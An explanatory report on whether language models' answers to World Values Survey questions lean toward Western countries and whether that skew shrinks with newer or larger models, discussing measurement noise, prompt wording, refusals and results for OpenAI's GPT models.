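# Does cultural skew in language models shrink with newer generations and larger scale?

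## What is cultural skew, and what would count as its shrinking?

Cultural skew is the degree to which a language model's answers to questions about values are closer to some countries' survey answers than to others'. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or Qwen, is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to produce more text. If a user asks whether abortion is ever justifiable, or how much God matters in life, the model will usually answer, and a researcher can compare its answer with those that people in Sweden, Jordan or Vietnam gave to the same question. Researchers have made many such comparisons since about 2022, and most have found that the models are closest to the societies that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic).

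Over those years, models have tended to become larger, to learn from more languages and to go through more training after the first stage. The skew may be shrinking as a result, because a model that has learned from more Nigerian or Indonesian text is less likely to answer as a Dane would. It may persist if English text and Western judgements of what makes a good answer still dominate the training. Or it may be giving way to a single default that all models share, whoever built them, and that need not match any country.

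Cultural skew can persist even as models converge. If every developer's model came to answer like an average Swede, the models would agree with one another, but the skew would be as large as ever. So researchers need to specify whether they expect the differences between models to change, or the skew itself, before they can say which view is right.

### The survey and the map

The usual human baseline is the World Values Survey (WVS), which Ronald Inglehart started in 1981 and which has since covered more than 120 societies. Roughly every five years, national teams give a long questionnaire to a representative sample of adults. In the seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, they aimed for an effective sample (the sample size corrected for how they drew it) of 1,200 people in most countries, 1,000 in the smallest and 1,500 in large and varied ones such as China or Brazil. They translated the questionnaire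 into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, which merges this wave with the European Values Study, includes 97,220 WVS respondents in 66 countries and territories. According to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, the final update added India only in April 2024, so studies that used an earlier version have no Indian answers from that wave.

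Values show in how people talk and behave as well as in their answers to a questionnaire, but the questionnaire has a practical advantage. According to *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), no other kind of data covers so many countries with the same questions and also records who each respondent is. However, most teams interviewed people face to face, while those in the United States, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands used the web, the post or the telephone. People may well answer a question about homosexuality differently with an interviewer in the room, so some of the measured gap between countries could come from these differences in method.

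Most studies of models use only ten of the survey's questions, the ones behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places each society on two axes. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, national pride and obedience, to secular-rational values, which stress secularism and autonomy. In *Changing Mass Priorities*, Inglehart and Welzel (2010) link this axis to the move from farming to industry. The second runs from survival to self-expression values, and they link it to the wealth and security of post-industrial societies, where people worry less about order and economic safety and care more about participation, tolerance and quality of life. *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to the survey's variables, reports that five indicators are enough to reproduce each axis. The ten indicators are listed below under the axis each mainly relates to.

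| Axis | What the question is about | How people answer |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | Importance of God | 1 to 10 |
| | Whether abortion is justifiable | 1 to 10 |
| | Pride in one's nationality | 1 to 4 |
| | Greater respect for authority in future | Good, bad, or don't mind |
| | Qualities that children should learn | Up to five from a list; independence and determination count against obedience and religious faith |
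| Survival to self-expression | Happiness | 1 to 4 |
| | Whether most people can be trusted | Yes, or one must be careful |
| | Signing a petition | Have done, might do, would never do |
| | Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 1 to 10 |
| | Goals for the country | Two of four: order, stable prices, more say for the people, free speech |

Countries differ greatly on such questions. The share of people who say that God is very important in their lives ranges from 3 percent in the most secular countries to 98 percent in the most traditional. Countries' positions are also stable. Inglehart and Welzel find correlations between one wave and the next of 0.95 for the survival axis and 0.92 for the traditional axis. They use this to defend an assumption made by every study in this field, that a country can be represented by its average. Italians disagree with each other, but most other nationalities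 lie at least one or two standard deviations from the Italian average, and nationality explains far more of the variation than education, income or sex does.

Inglehart and Welzel insist that modernization is not Westernization. All the high-income countries in their data rank high on both axes, in the upper right of the map, and the poorer ones lie in the lower left. "Western" is therefore a slightly loose word for the upper-right corner, where models tend to appear.

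A harder problem is that the axes may not mean the same thing in every country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a 2016 warning by Alemán and Woods that the WVS value scales lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. This means the questions may not group together in the same way in each country, or may not carry the same weight. Inglehart and Welzel do have some evidence of reliability. For example, their survey and the European Social Survey correlate at 0.97 on how many people never go to religious services. But that comparison covers 22 societies included in the European survey, so it doesn't show that the scales are reliable in Libya or Ghana. The human baseline is therefore least secure for many of the countries that lie furthest from the models.

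### Placing a model among the countries

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, set the pattern that many later studies follow. They gave five of OpenAI's GPT models the ten questions, each after an instruction such as "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." They used ten wordings of the instruction ("a typical person", "a world citizen" and so on) for every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could finish. A model's default answer is the one it gives under such an instruction, with no country or identity in the prompt. The role matters because some of the questions, such as those about national pride and signing petitions, don't apply to a program.

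The answers then go through the same arithmetic as a human respondent's:

1. Subtract the human average for each question and divide by the human standard deviation, so that a 1-to-10 scale and a 1-to-4 scale become comparable.
2. Multiply each result by a weight and add them up, once for each axis. The weights come from a principal component analysis of the human answers, a method that looks for the few weighted sums that capture most of the variation in many variables.
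3. Rescale the two sums to the published map: x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 for survival to self-expression, and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01 for traditional to secular-rational.
4. Average the positions over the wordings.

Cultural distance is the straight-line distance on the map between the model and a country, √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²). "Skew" means that the model is closer to some countries than to others. GPT-4o's default answers, for example, were 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

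The map's two coordinates capture only 39 percent of the variation in individual answers, so two models can share a position while giving different answers about, say, abortion and national pride. A country's position is an average over a thousand or more people who disagree, whereas a model's is an average over ten answers that may be nearly identical. If a model always answers 10 on a question where even the most liberal country averages less, its position can fall beyond that of every country.

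Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, avoid some of this. They ask the model to state what share of a population would choose each option, then calculate the average from those shares. They also weight the questions equally on each axis instead of using principal components. As a result, their map has a different scale. Countries fall within about 0.70 of zero on each axis, whereas the map of Tao and colleagues has distances of 4 or more, so distances from the two studies can't be compared with each other.

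Other researchers don't use the map. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares models with the whole distribution of answers to 101 WVS questions. Unlike a comparison of averages, this distinguishes a country split between 1 and 10 from one where everyone says 5 or 6. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts the survey's questions into psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence, by having five language models vote on where each question belongs. All five put the importance of friends under stimulation and conformity. A reader of Schwartz might have expected benevolence, which concerns the people close to one, so the models' agreement is perhaps weak evidence that the sorting is correct.

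### What changes when a model changes

Developers build a model in stages, each of which can affect its values. In pre-training, they adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up) so that it predicts what comes next in a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example answers. In preference training, people or automated systems rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. These later stages are together called post-training.

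Skew could enter anywhere along this route. The text may over-represent some societies, and so may the people who write the examples or do the rating. According to *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained with human feedback leaned toward the opinions of liberal, high-income, well-educated Americans. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* points out that there is no agreed standard for whose preferences should count, and each company follows its own approach.

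Comparisons of generations, meaning successive releases in a model family, are hard to interpret because a new release usually changes the size, the training text and the post-training together. According to Tao and colleagues, OpenAI introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training, with GPT-3.5-turbo and added a rule-based reward with GPT-4. They also report that OpenAI disclosed little about its training data after GPT-3. Tao and colleagues suggested that the new training methods might explain why the models' positions on the traditional axis varied between releases, but said they were speculating. Such a comparison can show whether the current product is less skewed than the old one, but not how a developer could reduce the skew.

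Scale is the size of a model in parameters, or the computation that went into training it. Many developers release one generation in several sizes at about the same time. Comparing these models can isolate the effect of size if the developer used the same text and the same post-training for all of them. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), for example, includes Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Similarly, comparing a base model with its post-trained version can isolate the effect of post-training.

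Many studies instead compare a dozen models from different developers on one date. If the larger or newer models show less skew, the cause may be their size or age, or the practices of the companies that can afford to build them.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

When a paper reports that models have become "less biased" or "better aligned" with the world's cultures, it may have any of the following in mind:

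- **Mean cultural distance:** how far the model's default answer lies from all the countries, on average.
- **The gap between the nearest and the furthest country:** how unequally the model's default serves them.
- **Country-conditioned error:** how far the model is from a country's survey answers when the prompt tells it to answer as a person from that country, averaged over countries.
- **Between-model spread:** how far apart the default answers of different models lie. Nguyen and Ahmad compute it, question by question, as the standard deviation of the models' average responses.

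An invented example shows how easily these can diverge. Suppose one question has answers on an open-ended scale, and countries A, B and C score 8, 5 and 2. An old model's default answer is 10, and its successor's is 9. The last row of the table adds a third model that answers 5.

| Default answer | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Mean distance | Gap, nearest to furthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
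| 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

When the model moves from 10 to 9, the mean distance falls by a fifth, and a paper could truthfully report an improvement. But the model has moved one point closer to all three countries, so C is still as much worse off than A as it was before. That gap begins to close only when the model's default moves past A, in among the countries. This situation is plausible, since Daryani and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' responses on psychological measures fell outside the range of the global data.

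Even the model at 5 doesn't reach zero on either measure, because no single answer can while countries disagree. "No skew" is therefore an impossible standard for a default answer, and it is fairer to compare the model with a well-placed single answer. On Daryani and colleagues' map, countries lie an average of 0.40 from the centre. When the prompt named no country, the four 2026 models they tested had average distances of 0.49 to 0.62 from the countries, so a model that always answered from the centre would have done better than all four.

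The mean also depends on which countries are in the sample. Without country C, the model at 9 has a mean distance of 2.5 instead of 4, though the model hasn't changed. Real studies use different samples. Tao and colleagues use 107 countries and territories, Nguyen and Ahmad use 88, and Daryani and colleagues use 40. When each country has equal weight, as in these averages, Andorra counts as much as Indonesia, so including many small European states lowers the mean distance of a model that answers like a European.

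When the prompt tells the successor model which country to speak for, it answers 8 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. The errors are 0, 1 and 2, so the model is still least accurate for C, but the mean error is 1, far below the mean distance of 4. Its default is still 9, so somebody who doesn't mention a country gets the same skewed answer as before. Daryani and colleagues report a drop of this kind in four models, whose mean distance fell to between 0.153 and 0.238 once the prompt named the country. This is good evidence that the models hold a fair amount of information about national differences, but it is no evidence that their defaults have become less skewed.

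The between-model spread needs two more models in the example, with old defaults of 8 and 12 beside the first model's 10. The standard deviation of the three is about 1.6. If all three developers then release successors that answer 9, the spread falls to zero, which shows that the models have converged completely but not where. Each model now has a mean distance of 4 and a gap of 6. The model that used to answer 8 has got worse, because its mean distance was 3.

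Each of the three candidate answers predicts a different pattern in these numbers. If the skew is shrinking, both the mean distance of the default and the gap between the nearest and furthest country should fall from one generation or size to the next, by more than the measurement noise, which can be large. If the skew persists, both should stay roughly where they were, however well the models do when a prompt names a country. If the models are converging on a common default, the spread should fall. Telling whether that default is Western or belongs to no society also requires the distance to the nearest country, which will be near zero if the models have settled on some society's values and large if they match none.

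### Whether less skew would be better

People can disagree about whether a smaller distance is an improvement, though the word "alignment", which many of these papers use for closeness to a country's answers, implies that it is. On the question about homosexuality, moving a model's default toward the countries furthest from it would often mean making it call homosexuality less justifiable. Some people would welcome that as respect for how most of the world thinks, and others would call it a plain moral mistake.

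The map itself is contested. The announcement of the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) described the drift toward secular and self-expressive values as "an emancipatory moral progression". On that view, a model in the upper right corner is merely ahead of most people. Fred Dervin, Robyn Moloney and Ashley Simpson argued in 2020 that the map is culturally essentialist and stigmatizes developing countries.

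There are good reasons to want a model to stay close to local values. Tao and colleagues worry that people who write emails and posts with a model's help may express more trust, or more support for gender equality, than they feel, which can make them seem like strangers to their own communities. But a national average mainly reflects the majority's values. A gay man in Jordan is as much a local user as anyone, yet when he asks a model for advice, he gains nothing from its having moved closer to the Jordanian mean. Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that an evaluation should describe which values a model enacts and leave open which it ought to have, and that distinction seems right for reading the evidence.

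The moral question matters more for some of the four numbers than for others. A prompt that asks how people in Jordan would answer has a factual answer, so a smaller error means greater accuracy. But survey results can't settle what the model should say when a user asks for its own view or for advice.

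## How reliable are the measurements that compare models?

A model may answer 9 to a ten-point question and then 6 when the same question follows a slightly different instruction. Researchers who compare two generations of models have to separate this effect of wording from a change in values, but for a long time few tried to.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues reviewed twelve studies that had given models the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place people on an economic and a social axis. Ten of the twelve used prompts designed to force the model to pick one of the four permitted answers, and only three tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompt. When Röttger and colleagues left out the forcing instruction, all ten of the models they tested gave many unusable answers, and almost all of the GPT models' answers were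 unusable. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were refusals. If a model picks a side only when the prompt forces it to, its choice is weak evidence of what it would tell an ordinary user.

Prompt wording also affected the scores. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the statement and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to "state" its opinion. That gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. But GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, so its direction was much steadier than its exact position.

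### Noise and the differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad measured the same problem on the cultural map. They tested 12 models between May and July 2026, so their study compares models at one date, not generations over time. Each model answered the ten map questions under 30 instructions, which combined ten ways of naming the respondent with three tones. The standard tone is the neutral one that Tao and colleagues used. The friendly tone adds phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative tone includes an instruction to answer "directly and decisively". Nguyen and Ahmad also repeated each question ten times in one wording, changing only the random seed, a number that determines which of several likely words the model picks.

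For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (seed deviation + prompt deviation) / between-model deviation

All three are standard deviations. The first two measure how much one model's answers vary across seeds and across the 30 instructions, and the third measures how much answers to that question vary between models. If the ratio is above 1, the noise in a single answer is larger than the typical difference between models.

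When Mistral-7B, a small French model, rated the importance of God from 1 to 10, its answers had a standard deviation of 2.26 across seeds and 3.74 across instructions. The standard deviation between the models' average answers was 1.90, so the sum of the first two figures is 3.16 times the third. A researcher who asked Mistral-7B only once could have recorded either a devout answer or an atheist one.

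The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that had enough answers, and exceeded 2 for 14 of them. The median was 0.87. The highest value was 5.56, on the abortion question, for AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers. It wouldn't be a fair summary of the problem, however, because AceGPT-7B gave a usable answer for only 5 of the 10 seeds and 9 of the 30 instructions.

Adding the two deviations is also pessimistic. If they are independent, they would usually be combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, which lowers Mistral-7B's ratio from 3.16 to 2.30. Doing the same for all of Nguyen and Ahmad's published values would move about a quarter of the 49 pairs below 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratios, however, are too low, because Anthropic's service doesn't let users set a seed, which makes the model's seed deviation zero by construction.

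The table gives each model's ratios and its position in the standard tone, averaged over ten wordings. Higher x means stronger self-expression values, and higher y means stronger secular-rational values.

| Model | x | y | Median ratio | Questions with ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
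| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | not placed | not placed | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | not placed | not placed | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |

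Larger models don't reliably give steadier answers. GPT-4o's answers varied more than GPT-4o-mini's under the same procedure, perhaps because GPT-4o reworded its answers and the software that read them counted the rewordings as different answers, though Nguyen and Ahmad have no direct evidence for this. Steady answers also don't make a model's position plausible. Qwen2.5-3B gave the steadiest answers of any model, but it lies so far up the secular axis that it falls outside their chart.

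Changing the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 map units and Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed models toward self-expression and secular values. Part of tone's effect is therefore a systematic bias, which a researcher can't remove by averaging over many wordings that share one tone.

The measured difference between a model and a country also depends on how the model picks its words. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four small models 143 WVS questions and measured the mean squared difference between their answers and each country's averages. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and picked its words partly at random, as chatbots usually do, it differed from the United States by 0.022, compared with 0.009 between the United States and Britain. When it always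 took the most probable next word, the difference rose to 0.188, which is larger than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

### What a high ratio shows

Nguyen and Ahmad call the between-model deviation the "cultural signal", but it only measures how much models disagree with each other. The ratio of noise to this deviation therefore rises when models converge, even if each is as steady as before. Suppose three models average 3, 6 and 9 on a question, and each has combined noise of 0.6. The standard deviation of the averages is 3, so the ratio is 0.2. If their successors average 8.5, 9 and 9.5 with the same noise, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the ratio rises to 1.2. The models are now hard to tell apart, but all three clearly answer about 9, far from a country that averages 2.

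This matters for Nguyen and Ahmad's recommendation to exclude questions with a ratio above 1 when attributing a culture to a model. Excluding them is sensible for finding out whether Claude is more secular than GPT-4o, but in a study of whether models are converging, it could discard the questions on which they have converged.

A high ratio also doesn't show that the shared position is noise. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place landed on the self-expression side of the map. If each had an even chance of landing on either side, this would happen about once in a thousand tries. The true probability is higher, because some of the models are related and random answers need not fall evenly around zero. Nguyen and Ahmad don't report where random answers would land, which would be a useful check. Even so, the result is hard to explain by random variation within each model. The models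 don't agree on the other axis, where six are on the secular side and four on the traditional side. The study therefore supports a common lean toward self-expression, which is only half of what "Western" usually means on this map.

A low ratio can mislead too, because models may differ in how they use a scale rather than in their values. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models personality and risk questionnaires. People who agree that they worry about things tend to disagree that they keep their cool, but models that agreed more with one kind of statement also agreed more with its opposite. On the personality questionnaire, this preference for one end of the scale accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people.

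Meyer and colleagues didn't test the map's questions, which offer some protection against response bias. A model that favours high numbers will rate God as very important and abortion as always justifiable, and these answers pull in opposite directions on the traditional axis. But the result means that the "signal" in the ratio could still contain a good deal of response bias. The commercial models in the study were also less biased than the open ones, so if newer models use scales more as people do, their positions could move without any change in values.

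### Does the instrument produce the skew?

Besides saying that positions are imprecise, Nguyen and Ahmad argue that the Western result comes at least as much from the survey, as researchers have administered it to models, as from the training text. Their evidence is that models built for Chinese or Arabic speakers don't move toward those populations. The three Qwen2.5 models sit on the self-expression side, and AceGPT-7B can't be placed. This counts against a simple link between a model's target language and its values, but it doesn't single out the survey as the cause, since the models may also share a lot of English text or similar post-training. To show that the survey is responsible, one would want a different result from a different instrument.

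Other tests have mostly given similar results. Libovický reports that *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), which uses Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, found the best alignment with the United States. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by David Rozado in which models' political lean kept its direction across many questionnaires. These tests aren't fully independent, because they share some weaknesses, such as fixed answer options. Röttger and colleagues removed the options and asked two models for free text, such as a blog post. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in the free text. The changes on the economic axis were mainly from left to right, while those on the social axis were mainly from authoritarian to libertarian. The multiple-choice format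 therefore distorted the answers, but it didn't create the models' social liberalism and may have hidden some of it.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the strongest case against these surveys in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested five large models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for three properties that survey studies tend to assume.

- **Stability:** a model's answers should survive trivial changes of format. Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the options on 180 opinion questions, or asked for the option's text instead of its number. The average answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between human answers in 15 countries.
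- **Extrapolation:** closeness to a culture on a few issues should predict closeness on others. They grouped 65 countries using some of Hofstede's dimensions and compared the result with the grouping from all six. With only a few dimensions, the match was close to chance.
- **Steerability:** a prompt should be able to make a model answer like people from a named country. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the distance between people of different countries. An automatically optimized prompt brought this down to 1.94.

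Instability is the most damaging failure for comparisons of models, because a new generation may score differently only because it reacts differently to the order of the options. Extrapolation also failed in human data, which is a reason not to treat ten questions as a summary of a culture, whether people or models answer them. Steerability concerns the answers a model gives when prompted to represent a particular country, so its failure is little evidence about the answers the model gives by default.

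Khan and colleagues also show how leaving out a neutral option can create a preference. Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o ranked the countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" in every comparison when Khan and colleagues added a neutral midpoint. Several of the map's questions also lack a midpoint, including those on happiness, trust and national pride. However, Khan and colleagues say their work doesn't show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

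There is also evidence that comparisons between models are more stable than the positions themselves. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the same two axes with 224 short scenarios, each offering two defensible courses of action. The share of self-expressive or secular choices was 0.80 when the models judged someone else's behaviour and 0.57 when they acted on a user's behalf. The order of the models changed much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, although some models in the middle moved by as many as 14 places. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) likewise reports that repeated tests contain stable information about each model, though the results still depend on the prompt.

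Didenko and colleagues never reworded the instructions or changed the order of the options, so their results call for some caution. Where they could identify the self-expressive or secular option, it came second 91.5 percent of the time. A model that prefers the second option, whatever it says, would therefore look consistently liberal.

### Problems that arise over time

**Hosted models can change without notice.** Researchers usually reach commercial models through a provider's server, and the provider can alter a model while keeping its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, a new hidden instruction and quantization (storing the parameters less precisely to save money) among the possible changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 hosted models from ten providers over more than four months, which found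 37 suspected changes in 29 of the models. The checks looked for shifts in the probabilities of single words, so some of the changes may not affect answers about values. But a researcher who tests an old model this year and compares it with last year's results can't assume that it's the same model. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so researchers can avoid the problem for these models by keeping their own copy. Nguyen and Ahmad saw no drift in the commercial models over their much shorter study.

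**Refusals remove the most divisive questions.** Llama3.1-8B declined to rate homosexuality and abortion under all 30 instructions, and AceGPT-7B did the same with national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad left both models off the map, because a position needs all ten answers. Other researchers might average over the remaining questions, which can create an apparent shift even when no stated value has changed. Suppose an old model rates homosexuality and abortion 10, and its successor refuses both questions but answers the other eight identically. The successor will then look closer to conservative countries.

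Giving refused questions a neutral score is no better. When Nguyen and Ahmad did this for AceGPT-7B as an illustration, the model landed near East Asia and Eastern Europe, but they warn that the method creates artificial stability. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also change the result. They first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B refused the original question. The median ratio for that item was 1.45 with their wording and 0.95 with the survey's.

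How readily models answer also differs between releases. Röttger and colleagues found that the newer of two GPT-4 versions was especially resistant to forced choices. This trend may not continue, and it depends on the format. Didenko and colleagues recorded only 51 explicit refusals among 148,500 English responses to their scenarios.

**The human baseline is fixed.** Most studies compare models with survey answers from 2017 to 2022. If two model generations are compared with the same baseline, any change in their distance from it must come from the models or the test. But a fixed baseline can't show whether a model has moved closer to people's current views. If a country has become more accepting of homosexuality since its survey, a newer model that has learned from recent text could match today's population better and still score worse. The strong correlations between survey waves that Inglehart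 and Welzel report don't rule this out, since countries can keep their order while all moving in the same direction. Newer models have also had more opportunity to learn from the published survey results, which could improve their country-conditioned answers in particular.

### How large must a change be?

The reliability of a comparison on a single question depends on how many wordings the researcher uses. If a model's answers vary across wordings with standard deviation s, the average over k wordings has a standard error of s/√k. The difference between two equally noisy generations has a standard error of s√(2/k), and a change should be about twice that, or 2.8s/√k, to be taken seriously. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the importance of God, s is 1.78. With one wording per generation, only a change of about 5 points on the ten-point scale would meet that threshold. With ten wordings the threshold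 is 1.6 points, and with thirty it is 0.9. This calculation assumes the wordings are independent, which is optimistic if they share a tone.

When a model's position on the map moves, its distance to any country changes by no more than the length of that move. The tone shifts therefore also limit how much tone alone could change a model's mean cultural distance. If two studies used different instructions, a difference of less than about 2.4 map units between an old model and a new one could be due to tone, judging by the most sensitive model that Nguyen and Ahmad tested. Using the same instructions for both generations only partly solves this problem, because one may react strongly to tone and the other hardly at all. A smaller change can still be convincing if the researcher tests both generations in several tones, and the change has the same direction in each tone and exceeds the tone shifts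 of both models.

Even a change that passes this test might not reflect a trend across generations. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini belong to the same family, and Nguyen and Ahmad tested them with the same questions in the same period, but the two models were 3.05 map units apart, more than any tone shift in the study. If models in the same family can differ this much, a similar gap between one release and the next is weak evidence of a trend. To show one, several successive releases, or several families, would have to move in the same direction.

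## Have newer commercial models moved away from Western values?

The best early evidence comes from Tao and colleagues, because they put the same ten questions to five successive models from one company, OpenAI. The models range from GPT-3, released in May 2020, to GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

### Five OpenAI models

Tao and colleagues started with survey answers from 393,536 people, collected between 2005 and 2022. If a country was surveyed more than once, they averaged its results, so its position can be an average over more than a decade. They dropped Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because each had no valid answers to at least one of the ten questions. All five have Muslim majorities, and the models tended to be furthest from countries like these, so including them would probably have raised the average distances a little. But it would have done so for every model, so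 the comparison between models is still fair.

The table lists the models in order of release. "Gap" is the distance to the furthest country minus the distance to the nearest. Tao and colleagues name both countries for every model except GPT-3.

| Model | Mean distance, default | Nearest country | Furthest country | Gap | Mean distance, country named | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
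| GPT-3 | 2.39 | – | – | – | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | Sweden, 0.24 | Jordan, 5.14 | 4.90 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | Australia, 0.86 | Jordan, 4.19 | 3.33 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | Netherlands, 0.21 | Jordan, 4.34 | 4.13 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | Finland, 0.20 | Jordan, 4.10 | 3.90 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The mean distance for default answers shows no steady trend. It rose by 0.96 from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5-turbo, fell by 0.66 with GPT-4, hardly changed with GPT-4-turbo and fell by 0.29 with GPT-4o, which returned it to the GPT-3 level after four years.

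Whether newer models show progress therefore depends on the starting point. The mean distance has fallen by 28% since GPT-3.5-turbo but hasn't fallen at all since GPT-3. GPT-3's figure is less certain than GPT-3.5-turbo's because it comes from a single wording of the instruction.

The dates of the tested versions make a trend even harder to see. The fall of 0.66 is between versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 that are both labelled 0613, for 13 June 2023. The fall of 0.29 is between versions of GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o dated 9 April and 13 May 2024, only five weeks apart. These differences probably have more to do with how OpenAI built each model than with the passage of time.

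GPT-4o was less skewed than GPT-3.5-turbo on both measures that matter for default answers. It was 1.04 units closer to each of Jordan, Libya and Ghana, the three countries furthest from both models, and the gap between the nearest and furthest country shrank by a full unit. But this only moved the model from near Sweden to near Finland, and GPT-4o was still about twenty times as far from Jordan as from Finland.

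GPT-4 had the smallest gap of all because it wasn't very close to any country. Even Australia, its nearest, was 0.86 away. It was no closer to Jordan than GPT-4o was.

All five models were on the self-expression side of the map, a bias that Tao and colleagues call "remarkably consistent". They report more variation on the other axis, with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o more secular, GPT-4-turbo more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 near the world average. That description is hard to reconcile with the distances they report. GPT-4-turbo was 0.21 from the Netherlands and GPT-4o was 0.45, so the two models can't have been more than 0.66 apart. GPT-4-turbo may have been a little more traditional than GPT-4o, but it was too close to the Netherlands to be traditional by world standards.

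### What naming a country did

Tao and colleagues then told each model whom to speak for, with instructions such as "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". According to their summary, this brought the recent models closer to 71–81% of countries. It also helped with every older version, and GPT-3 came closer to a larger share of countries than GPT-4o did.

Naming the country cut the mean distance by 12% for GPT-3 and 16% for GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 39% for GPT-4 and 35% for both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. OpenAI's models therefore became better at describing other societies when GPT-4 arrived, and this ability changed little afterward. Their default answers, however, were no closer to those of people around the world than GPT-3's were.

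The improvement was also very uneven across countries. When the prompt named the country, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Its distances from Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland also rose by more than two units each, and its distance from Taiwan, already 2.40, rose to 3.94.

GPT-4o's default answers were almost exactly right for Finland, which left little room for improvement but doesn't explain why the answers became so much worse when the prompt named the country. The answers for the four European countries moved away by very similar amounts, between 2.03 and 2.23, so GPT-4o may have reproduced one exaggerated stereotype of what people in rich European countries think. This is only a guess, because Tao and colleagues don't report in which direction the answers moved. A Finn who mentioned Finland would still have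 had a worse match than one who didn't.

### Tests of later models

According to MacAndrew's *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026), *Which Humans?* (2023), by Mohammad Atari and his colleagues, treated ChatGPT as one more country in the World Values Survey and compared it with national averages from 94,278 people in 65 nations. The study used a wide range of answers on morality, politics, well-being and other subjects, not only the ten map questions. It reduced these answers to two dimensions and grouped countries that lay close together. ChatGPT fell in the Western group, and its answers were statistically closest to those of Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

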